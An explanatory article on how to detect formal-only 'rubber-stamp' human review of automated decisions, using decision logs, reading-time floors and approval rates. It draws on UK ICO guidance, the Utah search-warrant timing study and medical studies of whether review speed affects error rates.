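# Detecting rubber-stamping in human review of automated decisions: what review times, approval rates and reviewer workloads show

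## What is rubber-stamping, and what traces does it leave?

Organisations often let software propose decisions about people, such as whether to shortlist a job applicant, pay an insurance claim, grant a loan or stop a benefit. In many of these systems, the proposal takes effect only after a person has reviewed it. Rubber-stamping, or formal-only review, means that the reviewer confirms the system's output without examining whether it is right. Outsiders cannot see whether a reviewer was thinking, but they can sometimes obtain the review software's records and work out how long each review took, how often reviewers agreed with the system and how many cases each reviewer decided.

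*Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), includes a case study of a hiring manager. The employer uses a tool that scores applicants' answers to a set of questions and marks each applicant red, amber or green. The manager sees the marks, can open the answers behind them, and was trained to review all the scores. In practice the manager concentrates on the greens, may look at some ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO considers that the manager has rubber-stamped the red rejections.

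Suppose the tool proposes rejecting a red application and a manager opens the case. A careful manager might read the answers, compare them with the CV, and either agree that the applicant is unsuitable or decide that the tool has undervalued something. A hurried manager might click "reject" because of the colour alone. Formal-only review is hard to detect mainly because both reviews leave the same outcome in the record if the careful manager agrees with the tool.

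A reviewer who confirms a tool's output approves it, even if the output is a refusal, and a reviewer who changes or rejects the output overrides it. A manager who approves 98% of a tool's outputs may therefore have turned down nearly every applicant. Similarly, when an insurer's doctor signs a denial drafted by software, the doctor has approved the output and denied the patient's claim.

The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Most of them thought their tools only supported human decisions, since managers looked at the scores and picked candidates by hand. But the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates, and in some cases no human intervened. One recruitment round could therefore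 include real review of the candidates who got through but none of those who were rejected, and an average over the whole round would not show the difference.

### What formal-only review is not

A fast review is not necessarily formal-only. If a driving job requires a lorry licence and the first line of the application states that the applicant has none, a manager can verify the rejection in five seconds. The manager has still examined whether the output is right, and needed little time because the question was easy.

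A wrong result does not make a review formal-only. A manager who reads every answer, weighs them and wrongly confirms a rejection has made an honest error. When the tool is good, a manager who reads nothing will often confirm a long run of correct outputs, and this can continue for months without a visible mistake.

Whether a formal-only review is also misconduct depends on what the reviewer knew and intended. A reviewer may have too many cases, or no real permission to disagree. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' data protection authority, gives an example from Poland. Between 2014 and 2019, the country's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had the authority to override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.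 An adviser in such an office who confirmed every category was doing what the manager wanted.

### Why attention falls when the system is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. The ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?* attributes it to a belief that models are objective because they are based on mathematics and data. People then trust the output regardless of its accuracy and stop questioning it.

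The bias also affects reviewers who do look. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in the journal *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists evaluated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested classification from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. Their review was not formal-only, because they examined the images. A log of their work might well show plausible review times and the right files open. Review times and approval rates are better suited to detecting reviewers who don't examine the case than those who do but are swayed by the system's suggestion.

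Some of the reasons reviewers stop checking are close to rational. Suppose a tool is wrong in one case out of a hundred and a reviewer decides fifty cases a day. On average, the reviewer meets one error every two days, and the other 99 checks don't change the outcome. The EDPS calls the resulting decline in vigilance well documented among people who supervise automated systems.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted output without evaluating it carefully. The interviewees checked less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry, and when the AI had been doing well. One described examining the system's work at first, then handing the job over once satisfied. Some knew they had stopped checking, while others noticed only after something went wrong, such as an AI citing an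 article that did not exist.

The team then ran an experiment in which 36 participants completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes contained a defect that made a check fail visibly, and sometimes contained a silent defect that passed the checks. Participants readily identified the faulty work when the failure was visible, but they often missed the silent defects, and were often highly confident when they did. The effect may be larger or smaller for caseworkers than for programmers supervising an agent. But the silent defects resemble errors in a review queue, where the manager gets no alert when the system wrongly rejects an applicant.

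Reviewers can lose the ability to check decisions, as well as the will to make the effort. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply a 1983 argument by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge to AI agents. She argued that the more an automated system does, the more its operator's skills and grasp of the situation decay, until the operator is least prepared when needed. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must keep confirming an agent's requests stop paying close attention to what they confirm. Theirs is a position paper that relies partly on users' own reports. It says that people handle routine decisions by quick rules of thumb and do not easily switch to slow analysis in the middle of a task. This fits the hiring manager, for whom the red mark on the screen is a very quick rule of thumb. *LAAF* (2026), a framework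 for accountability in applications of language models, adds that review decays into "ceremonial" sign-off when reviewers have too much to do or when the output reads well enough.

### What the law asks of a reviewer

In the UK, the legal status of a decision can depend on whether human review was meaningful. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added Article 22A to the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, and the article has been fully in force since 5 February 2026. It defines a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. When such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, the organisation must tell the person about it, let them make representations, and enable them to obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

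Article 22A does not define "meaningful". Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, and the government can settle particular kinds of case by regulation. Another part of the same Act, on the intelligence services, shows how much the word matters. There, a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. The hiring manager who clicked through the reds had that opportunity, so those rejections would count as partly human under the intelligence services' test, but they do not under the ICO's reading of Article 22A.

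The ICO distinguishes a reviewer who can exercise real influence over a decision before it applies, and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it, from one who simply applies the system's result without meaningfully considering whether it was appropriate. The ICO's draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) adds that reviewers should have the training to understand the logic and limitations of the automated decision-making (ADM) system, and should take into account the data and factors behind the decision. They should meet the criteria every time they decide about a person. Ad hoc spot checks are therefore not enough, because the unchecked decisions have had no meaningful human involvement. The draft also asks organisations to record how the human was involved. The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026).

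A review carried out after the decision, at the affected person's request, is a separate category. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* calls it human intervention and describes it as a remedy for a decision that was already solely automated.

Under the ICO's older AI guidance, written for the previous version of the law, decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs. Routine agreement alone is not enough to fail this test. The guidance tells organisations to analyse why and how often reviewers accept or reject outputs. An approval rate helps show whether reviewers routinely agree, but organisations need other evidence to show that reviewers genuinely assessed the outputs.

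The EDPS sets a different standard, in a document that disclaims any legal interpretation. It defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions, and effective oversight as involvement that has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. Both definitions depend on the results of the review, whereas the ICO's criteria mostly concern what the reviewer does and is able to do. A conscientious reviewer who reads every file but never improves a decision could satisfy the ICO and still fall short of the EDPS's standard. Timestamps are of little use in judging whether a review meets that standard, because doing so requires knowing which outputs were wrong.

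Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that enables overseers to remain aware of automation bias and to disregard, override or reverse an output (European Commission, *Article 14*). These duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in areas such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers fails to adequately address design and context, which also cause the bias. Even with the ability to override that Article 14 secures, a reviewer may still approve an output without examining it.

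### What a decision log holds

Evidence of what reviewers did comes mostly from the decision log, which review software records as people work through a queue. A useful log holds the case number, the reviewer, the system's output, the times when the reviewer opened and decided the case, the outcome, the documents the reviewer opened and any reason given. The EU AI Act requires similar logs for one narrow class of system, remote biometric identification. Its rules, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12* reproduces, require logs of the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

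Logs should record overrides in more detail. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for work shared by people and AI agents, would record the original output, the exact change, the result, the reviewer, the rationale and the time. It also includes an optional marker for whether an edit changed only the wording of a decision or the decision itself. Without that marker, a reviewer who corrects grammar in rejection letters can appear to disagree with the system often.

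The following log is invented, but it has the shape of the ICO's case. Two managers, A and B, work through six applications.

| Case | Reviewer | System output | Opened | Decided | Outcome | Documents opened | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | A | Green: progress | 09:00:00 | 09:06:30 | Progress | Answers, CV | Strong relevant experience |
| 102 | A | Red: reject | 09:06:40 | 09:06:46 | Reject | None | None |
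| 103 | A | Red: reject | 09:06:50 | 09:06:55 | Reject | None | None |
| 104 | A | Amber: reject | 09:07:00 | 09:10:40 | Progress | Answers | Tool missed a qualification |
| 105 | B | Red: reject | 09:00:10 | 09:04:10 | Reject | Answers | Lacks required licence |
| 106 | A | Red: reject | 09:11:00 | 09:11:07 | Reject | None | None |

Review time is the time from opening to decision. Manager A's five reviews took 390, 6, 5, 220 and 7 seconds. The median is 7 seconds, but the two long reviews raise the mean to about 126 seconds, which makes the typical review look longer than it was.

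The approval rate is the number of approvals divided by the number of outputs reviewed. Reviewer A approved four of five outputs, for an approval rate of 80% and an override rate of 20%. Neither rate looks alarming, but both combine different kinds of output. Among the reds alone, A approved all three, with a median review time of 6 seconds.

Approver load is the number of cases each reviewer decides in a period. Reviewer A decided five cases that morning and reviewer B decided one, so A decided 83% of them. Six cases are far too few to support any conclusion. A real analysis would use hundreds or thousands, but the calculation would be the same.

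In case 105, B confirmed a red rejection, as A did three times, and all four entries count as approvals. B's entry differs because B spent four minutes on the case, opened a document and gave a reason. Even these are only indirect evidence of careful review. Dissanayake and colleagues caution that continued activity on a screen may be routine clicking, and that long stretches with little activity may be careful reading. B could have opened the answers and left the desk. A could have seen everything relevant to case 102 on the summary screen, in which case six seconds might have been enough. To judge that, an analyst has to know how much there was to read.

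## When is a review too short to have been a real one?

In the invented log, manager A rejected case 102 after six seconds. In that time a person can read about 24 words at an ordinary speed, or 65 at 650 words a minute, which is faster than most people can skim. That might be enough for a short summary screen, but not for 600 words of answers.

To judge whether a review was too short to be real, we need to know how long the reviewer had the case open and how much text the decision required them to read. Either figure is easy to get wrong.

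### What the clock measures

Police officers in Utah apply for search warrants through an electronic system. The system alerts the judge on call and records the time from when the judge opens the application to when the judge approves or denies it. In that time, the judge has to read the application and decide, and may also edit the warrant (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025). Their paper, *Unwarranted Warrants?*, calls the logged time a "top-end measure" of review, because it includes everything else the judge did while the application was open.

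If an analyst has only the times when a case arrived and was decided, the measured time includes the wait in the queue as well as the review. Until March 2017, the Utah system recorded when an officer submitted a warrant application and when the judge decided it, but not when the judge opened it. The Salt Lake Tribune's *New data show Utah judges are often spending less than three minutes* (2018) reports that half of the 2016 warrants were approved within ten minutes of submission, including the wait for a judge to look. After the system began recording when judges opened applications, nearly 60% of warrants were approved less than three minutes after opening.

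Review times measured from when the reviewer opens a case can still include idle time. The longest review in the Utah data lasted 181,774 minutes, or about 126 days, presumably because a judge opened the application and forgot about it. Shorter interruptions, such as a ten-minute phone call, are much harder to spot.

Researchers who study doctors' use of electronic health records often try to exclude idle time by counting only active use. Their methods can be hard to check. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records*, a survey of this literature, found that only 34 of the 58 articles that measured active use explained how they defined it. Measures from Epic, a large supplier of health-record software, use a five-second threshold to identify inactivity. This excludes breaks, but it may also exclude careful reading done without touching the mouse.

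The time between opening a case and deciding it is an upper limit on the reviewer's attention only if the reviewer didn't consider the case before opening it. If a reviewer spends an hour on a printed list of twenty cases and then approves them all on screen in a minute, the log shows three seconds for each. Batch sign-off can push recorded times close to zero, so a figure like the 1.2 seconds reported for some insurance denials raises the question of whether it happened there. Reviewers may also discuss a case with a colleague before opening it. De Figueiredo and colleagues understood from Utah judges that the judges rarely pass applications to clerks and only occasionally speak to the officer before deciding, so work outside the system is probably a small factor there.

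Software faults could also explain short times. Some Utah judges said that the system had logged them out in the middle of a review and they had to log on again. If the clock restarted when they did, a ten-minute review could appear in the data as a one-minute review. The researchers looked for signs of this and questioned the data administrators, but found none. They concede that restarts would probably not show up in the version of the data they received.

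The most direct way to check a log is to have someone watch the work and write down the times. *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* calls such time-and-motion studies the gold standard for validating log data. *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* describes one that covered 101 clinic visits. Observers noted events such as a doctor logging on or off, and the researchers compared these notes with the audit log. For doctors' log-ins, the standard deviation of the differences was more than seven times the average difference, so errors in opposite directions largely cancelled out. Such a log can be accurate on average but well off for a particular visit, so a single short entry is weak evidence against an individual. Even accurate log-in times would not show whether a doctor read anything while logged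 on.

Nobody seems to have done the same for Utah's warrant clock. However, de Figueiredo and colleagues summarise a 1985 study in which Richard Van Duizend and others watched 84 warrant proceedings and found that the median took 2 minutes 12 seconds. Those judges worked in person and on paper, so the study doesn't validate Utah's timestamps, but it makes faulty software less likely to be the sole explanation for a median of two or three minutes.

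### The reading-time floor

The reading-time floor is the shortest time in which a person could read the material that the decision requires:

reading-time floor = number of words ÷ reading speed

The median affidavit (the officer's sworn statement) that Utah judges approved was 979 words long, or about four double-spaced pages. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite Marc Brysbaert's analysis of 190 studies, which found that adults silently read non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that speed, the median affidavit takes about 4 minutes 7 seconds to read (979 ÷ 238 = 4.11 minutes).

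Judges may well read faster. Law students read court opinions considerably faster than lay readers, and practised readers of a standard document know where to look. No rigorous estimate exists for judges, so the researchers tried a range of speeds up to 650 words a minute. In a podcast interview, Proof Over Precedent's *Do Judges Actually Read Search Warrants?* (2026), Hashimoto, the linguist on the team, put skimming at around 450 words a minute and said 650 is faster than scanning a page for one specific item. At 650 words a minute, the median affidavit would take at least 90 seconds to read.

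The floor also depends on which words are counted. A Utah affidavit gives the officer's details, the alleged crime, and the place and property to be searched, followed by a "hero statement" about the officer's experience, the facts that justify the search, and a formal request. A judge who has seen the same hero statement fifty times has little reason to read it again, so the researchers made two shorter counts. One leaves out the 188 words of standard wording in the general form, and the other includes only the facts. The table gives the floor for each median length, in minutes and seconds.

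| Text the judge reads | Median words | At 238 words a minute | At 450 | At 650 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole affidavit | 979 | 4:07 | 2:11 | 1:30 |
| Without standard wording | 791 | 3:19 | 1:45 | 1:13 |
| Facts only | 465 | 1:57 | 1:02 | 0:43 |

The floor for a typical application therefore ranges from 43 seconds to over four minutes. An organisation that wants to use floors should first decide which documents a reviewer must read, and only then look at review times. Otherwise critics will calculate the floor from the whole file and defenders from the summary line.

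The calculation leaves out time for thinking about the text, comparing documents or clicking, so it favours the reviewer. An auditor can favour the reviewer further by assuming a fast reading speed and counting only the shortest text that could support a decision. A review shorter than the resulting minimum is hard to explain by quick reading.

It is best to compare the time spent on each review with the time needed to read that file. If the median review takes two minutes and the median file takes three to read, the quick reviews may all belong to short files, and nobody may have skipped anything. Where word counts exist for every case, the analyst can divide words by minutes and look for speeds that no reader could reach.

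### Three minutes for a search warrant

The Utah study is the most detailed published example of this method, but it offers no evidence on automation bias because its judges review requests written by police officers, not the output of automated systems. Otherwise the task is much like reviewing a tool's output on a screen. The judge has to decide whether the officer has shown probable cause, a fairly low bar that requires reasonable grounds to believe that a crime took place and that the search will turn up evidence of it.

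The state refused the researchers' request for the timestamps, then granted it on appeal. De Figueiredo and colleagues explain in their appendix that they downloaded the warrants one at a time because the court database forbids automated copying. The data cover 33,465 reviews by about 120 judges between March 2017 and January 2020. Times in the table are again in minutes and seconds.

| Outcome | Reviews | Fastest tenth took at most | Median | Mean | Mean without 17 extreme cases |
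|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 0:57 | 2:50 | 14:23 | 6:47 |
| Denied | 2,195 | 2:33 | 6:54 | 108:48 | 20:51 |
| Withdrawn by the officer | 1,453 | 0:30 | 6:32 | 64:29 | 38:04 |
| All | 33,465 | 0:57 | 3:03 | 22:45 | 9:03 |

Half of all reviews took 3 minutes 3 seconds or less. A tenth of the approvals took under 57 seconds, including the time the judge needed to get through the form.

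Denials took more than twice as long as approvals, even though a judge can deny an application as soon as one required element is missing but has to find all of them before approving it. De Figueiredo and colleagues think that judges open an application expecting to approve it, finish quickly if everything looks normal and slow down when something does not. The software may also account for some of the gap, because a judge has to give a reason for a denial, while the system fills in most of the text of an approval.

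Judges approved 93% of applications at the first submission and 98% eventually, excluding those that officers withdrew. Including withdrawals lowers the rates to about 90% and 97%, as Máximo Langer points out in a review of the study for Jotwell. Because approvals are so common, the overall review times mostly describe approvals. The state keeps the text of approved applications only, so every comparison of review time with application length leaves out applications that judges denied.

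### Do judges take longer over longer applications?

If judges read what they approve, a long affidavit should take longer to review than a short one. The researchers found a linear correlation of 0.069 between word count and review time, which means length accounts for less than half of 1% of the variation in time. In UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform*, de Figueiredo says the weak correlation suggests "a perfunctory reading".

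The correlation alone is weak evidence for that. Correlations of this type are very sensitive to extreme values, and even after the team removed the seventeen longest cases, the data still included approvals that stayed open for up to 43 hours. A few reviews left open and unattended could hide a real relationship among the ordinary ones.

The team's own regression did find that judges spent longer, on average, on longer affidavits. It estimated how review time changed with length while holding constant the type of warrant, the judge's background, the district, and the date and hour. In the version the researchers prefer, each additional word added about a tenth of a second to an approval, a statistically significant increase. That works out to about 600 words a minute, which is roughly scanning speed, so the added time was too short to read the extra text at an ordinary pace.

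The medians for different types of crime suggest something similar. Motor vehicle warrants had a median length of 659 words and a median approval time of 1 minute 58 seconds. Dividing length by time gives 335 words a minute. Warrants for vice and morals offences had medians of 1,416 words and 3 minutes 49 seconds, which gives 371 words a minute. All six of the study's categories fall between 335 and 411. These ratios look like a fairly steady pace, faster than ordinary reading but slower than skimming, although De Figueiredo and colleagues argue that times differ too little between categories to reflect the differences in length.

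A steady median pace is a poor guide to the fastest reviews, however. One plot compares the time each approval took with the time needed to read the affidavit at speeds from 350 to 650 words a minute. A substantial share of approvals were too quick for the judge to have read the whole affidavit, even at 650 words a minute.

### Testing the innocent explanations

Judges and lawyers who saw early versions of the results suggested reasons why a quick review might still be a proper one. The team tested several of these reasons by removing the cases each would explain.

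Drink-driving warrants were the most obvious candidates for quick review. Officers need them urgently, because the driver's body is breaking down the alcohol that a blood test would measure, and the applications differ in little more than names, dates and places. Judges approved 6,256 of them, with a median review time of 1 minute 58 seconds. Without them, the median for approvals rises from 2 minutes 50 seconds to 3 minutes 11 seconds.

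Judges also said they skip standard wording. Leaving it out of the word counts lifts some reviews above the reading-speed lines, and counting only the facts lifts more, but many stay below. The language model the team used to pick out the facts tended to err by missing factual text, so the facts-only count probably understates how much the judges had to read. The correlation between review time and length was no stronger for the facts alone, at 0.066.

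Repetition among applications does not appear to explain the fast approvals. Judge James Blanch and other court officials told the Salt Lake Tribune that one large investigation can produce several applications with the same facts, so a judge who has just read the first has little new to read in the others. The researchers compared every pair of approved affidavits using Jaccard similarity, the proportion of two texts' combined material that appears in both, and dropped every affidavit that scored 0.9 or more against any other. This removed nearly half of them. The remaining approvals should have been slower if repetition explained the speed, but their median was 2 minutes 38 seconds, 12 seconds faster than before.

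Excluding resubmissions raises the median time for all reviews only slightly, from 3 minutes 3 seconds to 3 minutes 5 seconds. A judge who has denied an application may need only a moment to see that the officer has fixed it, but such cases are rare.

A judge might also stop reading as soon as the facts are sufficient. The researchers could not rule this out, but they think it unlikely to explain the results, partly because time and length were so weakly related across crimes of very different complexity. They add that facts near the end of an affidavit can undermine those at the beginning, and that an officer may ask to search several things but show grounds for only some.

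Most of these checks remove only one explanation at a time, so several explanations together could still account for the fast approvals. A stricter check covered only approvals that took a minute or less and excluded both drink-driving cases and resubmissions, which left 1,863. The median time in this group was 43 seconds and the median length was 1,008 words, of which about 438 were facts. Even at a fast 650 words a minute, reading 438 words takes 40 seconds, which would leave a judge with a typical case three seconds for everything else. About half of these affidavits had a close match elsewhere in the data, so repetition may still explain some of the fast approvals.

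The team read 40 of the 1,863 fast cases at random. In some, the text was so short or so standard that a quick approval was reasonable. In others, there was no apparent justification for the speed. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time raid in which police could enter without knocking. The request contained nearly 2,700 words of dense factual argument, so reading it all in that time would have meant reading about 3,500 words a minute. Another judge took 39 seconds to approve the seizure of a rose gold iPhone with a clear case and a broken screen protector. The officer had filled in the form wrongly, and the warrant named neither an owner nor a place. The researchers think the mistake was probably harmless in practice, although the warrant as written covered anyone's phone of that description. The sample cannot show whether fast reviewers make more mistakes than slow ones, because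 it included no slow cases.

### Differences between judges

Approval times varied more between judges than we would expect if their cases were similar and a warrant simply needed three minutes. Most judges had a median approval time between two and four minutes, but twenty had a median of two minutes or less, and a few had a median of about one minute. In the district that includes Salt Lake City, the slowest judges took nine or ten times as long as the fastest. De Figueiredo and colleagues call it "objectively problematic" that any judge decides half of their warrants in about a minute, but they also take the spread as a sign that not all of Utah's judges are rubber-stamping.

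Some of the spread may come from differences in the warrant requests each judge received, since they were not assigned at random. Senior judges may be able to choose shifts with simpler requests, and some officers told the researchers that they waited to apply until a judge they preferred was on duty.

Experience can also shorten reviews, so a low median time can come from a reviewer who knows what to check as well as from one who has stopped checking and defers to the police. Judges approved warrants about 13 seconds faster for each additional year on the bench. After allowing for other factors, former criminal defence lawyers were more than two minutes faster than other judges, although the researchers had expected former prosecutors to be the faster group. Defence lawyers may have learned where warrants usually go wrong and look there first, though the data can't confirm it.

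Blanch told the Tribune that a review usually takes five to ten minutes. The researchers recalled on Proof Over Precedent that when they showed other judges the results, the judges disagreed about whether three minutes is enough for a typical warrant, but nearly all were worried about approvals in under one minute. In CBS News' *How does a search warrant get approved?*, the law professor Julie Jonas says that nothing requires a judge to spend any particular amount of time on an affidavit.

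### Twelve minutes or three?

In April 2026, the Utah Judiciary publicly disputed the study in a statement quoted in KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026). It said it had raised concerns about the methods and pointed out inaccuracies in the underlying data almost a year before publication, and that the researchers had chosen not to make the corrections it suggested. According to the judiciary's own data, judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant.

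The twelve-minute average and the study's three-minute figure could both be right. KSL NewsRadio calls the study's figure an average too, but it is a median, the middle value when all the reviews are ordered by length. "Average" usually refers to the mean, which is the total time divided by the number of reviews. Suppose a judge reviews ten warrants, spends three minutes on each of nine, and leaves the tenth open for 93 minutes over lunch. The total is 120 minutes, so the mean is 12 minutes, while the median is three.

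Review times nearly always have this lopsided shape, because a review can't take less than zero seconds but has no maximum length. In the Utah study, the mean of all 33,465 reviews was 22 minutes 45 seconds. When the researchers removed seventeen reviews that had lasted more than 60 hours, the mean dropped to 9 minutes 3 seconds. Those seventeen, about one review in 2,000, account for roughly 60% of the total review time. The judiciary's 12 minutes lies between the two means, so a slightly different rule about which cases to exclude could produce it from the same records. The Salt Lake Tribune's 2018 figures had the same pattern, with a mean of about eight minutes even though nearly 60% of approvals took less than three.

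The median review time and the fastest tenth of review times are more useful than the mean for detecting rubber-stamping, because an hour spent on one difficult case can raise the mean even if the reviewer did not read the other nine. The mean is better for planning staff numbers, since multiplying it by the number of cases gives the total hours, once times from windows left open and abandoned are excluded.

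The difference between mean and median resolves the apparent contradiction but not the whole dispute. The statement quoted by KSL NewsRadio does not specify the inaccuracies, the period that the 12 minutes covers, or whether the clock started when the judge opened the application or when the officer submitted it. If the judiciary measured from submission, its figure includes waiting time. If the judiciary has evidence that the clock restarted when judges were logged out, some of the study's shortest times could be wrong, a fault the researchers say they might not have been able to detect. The judiciary could settle much of this by publishing the median and the fastest tenth from its own data and explaining how it cleaned them. People could still disagree about whether three minutes is enough, even if they accepted all the timing data.

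### What a short time can establish

If a review took less time than even a very fast reader would need for that file, an analyst who has ruled out restarts, batch sign-off and reading outside the system can conclude from the log that the reviewer did not read the whole file in that session. The no-knock warrant approved in 46 seconds is an example, since nobody could plausibly read 2,700 words in that time. A long review does not show that the reviewer read the file, since some of the time may have been idle.

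A decision made quickly is not necessarily wrong. The Utah researchers also read a random sample of 231 approved warrants from the full data. Several had very thin or inadequate grounds, but most of the approvals appear to have been justified, presumably including many quick ones. Police officers have good reason to submit applications that will pass, so a judge who approved everything unread would usually be right.

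Review time also can't show whether the reviewer needed to read the whole file, because that depends on the rules for the decision. A judge who reads only the first page of a warrant application may miss that the officer has justified searching a phone but not the house. A recruiter can stop reading once they see that an applicant lacks a required lorry licence. Under the ICO's draft guidance, manager A's employer would have to explain how A, in six seconds and with no documents open, considered the data behind a red mark.

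## Do faster reviews miss more errors?

A manager who rejects an application in six seconds has not read 600 words of answers, but might still catch as many errors as a colleague who takes four minutes. Review time is a useful warning sign only if shorter reviews tend to be worse. Most of the evidence on this is about doctors and people taking computer-based tests.

### Three explanations for the same log

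If quick reviews almost never end in an override, the reviewers may be hurrying and missing errors. They may also be experts who are quick and accurate because they know where to look. Practice alone can shorten reviews. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of abbreviated breast MRI (abMRI) interpretation training*, the median time per scan fell by 20 seconds in one group of readers and 31 seconds in another between the first 55 scans and the next 70. A third possibility is that the quick cases are easy ones, which the system usually gets right.

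Comparing fast and slow reviews can be misleading when the fast ones are mostly easy cases. In a hypothetical example, a reviewer decides 800 easy cases in about 20 seconds each and 200 hard ones in about three minutes each. The system is wrong in 1% of the easy cases and 15% of the hard ones. The reviewer catches half the errors in both groups and never overrides a correct output. The reviewer therefore misses four errors in the easy cases (0.5% of cases) and approves 99.5% of the outputs. In the hard cases, the reviewer misses 15 errors (7.5%) and approves 92.5%. The quick reviews look much more like rubber-stamping, and they also have a much lower rate of missed errors, although the reviewer was equally good at catching errors in both groups.

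| Explanation | What it does to the log | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Haste causes misses | Quick reviews with few overrides | The same reviewers on similar cases, with the speed set by the researcher |
| Expertise causes speed and accuracy | Quick reviewers with few mistakes | Each reviewer's fast work against the same reviewer's slow work |
| Easy cases cause speed and approval | Quick reviews with few overrides | Cases matched for difficulty, or allocated at random |

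### Radiologists at double speed

In a 2015 pilot study by Sokolovskaya and colleagues, cited in Applied Radiology's *The tradeoff dilemma*, five radiologists each reported 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and 12 of similar complexity at twice that speed. They made major misses in 6 of 60 scans (10%) at normal speed and 16 of 60 (27%) at double speed. Four of the five did worse at double speed. Since everyone worked at both speeds, differences in expertise can't explain the result.

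Five people is a small sample, though. In Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*, Muroff and Berlin criticize many papers on this question for relying on a few radiologists reading a limited number of scans, which is acceptable in a pilot but a poor basis for claims about all radiologists.

Other small experiments did not find the same loss. Whitaker and Cox, in *An investigation to ascertain whether or not time pressure influences the accuracy*, showed 30 X-rays to 21 student radiographers, in three groups of seven. Accuracy averaged 83% in the group with 15 seconds per image, 78% with 30 seconds and 75% with no limit. None of the differences was statistically significant. The slowest student in the unlimited group also had the lowest score, which may reflect that student's competence more than the effect of taking longer.

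Whitaker and Cox also summarise an experiment by Edwards and colleagues in which 14 radiologists read three batches of 30 images at different speeds. The radiologists raised fewer false alarms under time pressure, and nearly all of them coped with half their original time. But they said they could not have kept up that pace, as a reviewer with a permanent backlog would have to.

Hospital logs allow a test under ordinary working conditions. *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (AuntMinnieEurope, 2020) describes how the London radiologist Stefan Lazic collected 57 scans with a missed finding and measured the time between opening each scan and authorising its report. He compared each one with an error-free scan that the same person had reported, matched for type of scan, body part, reason for the scan and time of day. The matching controls for the reader's expertise and largely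 for the scan's difficulty.

CT scans with a missed finding took 25.8 minutes to review on average, and error-free ones took 25.0. For X-rays, the averages were 1.2 and 1.0 minutes. Review time therefore did not indicate which reports contained an error. However, CT times varied so much (the standard deviations were 15 to 17 minutes) that 27 pairs could not rule out a real difference of several minutes in either direction. Lazic also studied only errors that colleagues had brought to a departmental meeting.

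Obaro, Plumb and colleagues (2019), in *Computed tomographic colonography*, compared seven radiologists who had between them read 5,191 CT scans of the bowel for polyps, growths that can become cancerous. Radiologists who spent longer on scans they judged clear also found more confirmed polyps, but the relation was weak. A 16% longer reading time went with a 1% increase in the detection rate.

The hospital systems did not record when a radiologist opened a scan, so Obaro and colleagues measured reading time as the gap since the previous report. They discarded gaps under five minutes, assuming the radiologist had read the scan earlier and was only signing it off. This is sensible data cleaning, but it would also remove any scan that a radiologist signed off without looking. The study therefore provides evidence about fairly quick reading, but little about the extremely quick reading that matters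 for rubber-stamping.

### Does making people slow down help?

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera to the far end of the large bowel and looks for growths while drawing it back out. The time this withdrawal takes is a close equivalent of review time, and laboratory tests can confirm what the doctor finds.

*Colonoscopic withdrawal times and adenoma detection during screening colonoscopy* (2006) covered 2,053 screening examinations by 12 experienced doctors in one practice. Doctors who took an average of six minutes or more to withdraw the scope found growths in 28.3% of patients, compared with 11.8% for the faster doctors. The extra time may explain the difference, but a commentary in NEJM Clinician raises the possibility that the slower doctors were more thorough in general.

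Reviews can also take longer because the reviewer found something. *Association Between Colonoscopy Withdrawal Time and Adenoma Detection* (Khader, Artoul and colleagues, 2026) covers 31,780 colonoscopies. Doctors found adenomas, a common type of precancerous growth, in 7.7% of the fastest quarter of examinations and 36.5% of the slowest quarter. The recorded time includes removing growths, so part of this gap exists because finding a growth makes the examination longer.

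To get around this, Khader and colleagues measured each doctor's speed only on examinations in which the doctor found no polyp and took no sample, then compared it with the doctor's detection rate across all examinations. Among 107 doctors, detection was 14.6% in the fastest quarter and 21.0%, 22.2% and 23.6% in the successively slower quarters. The nearly fivefold gap shrank to about 1.6-fold, partly because this analysis compared doctors' averages instead of single examinations. Most of the increase in detection came at the fast end, and the curve flattened after about seven minutes.

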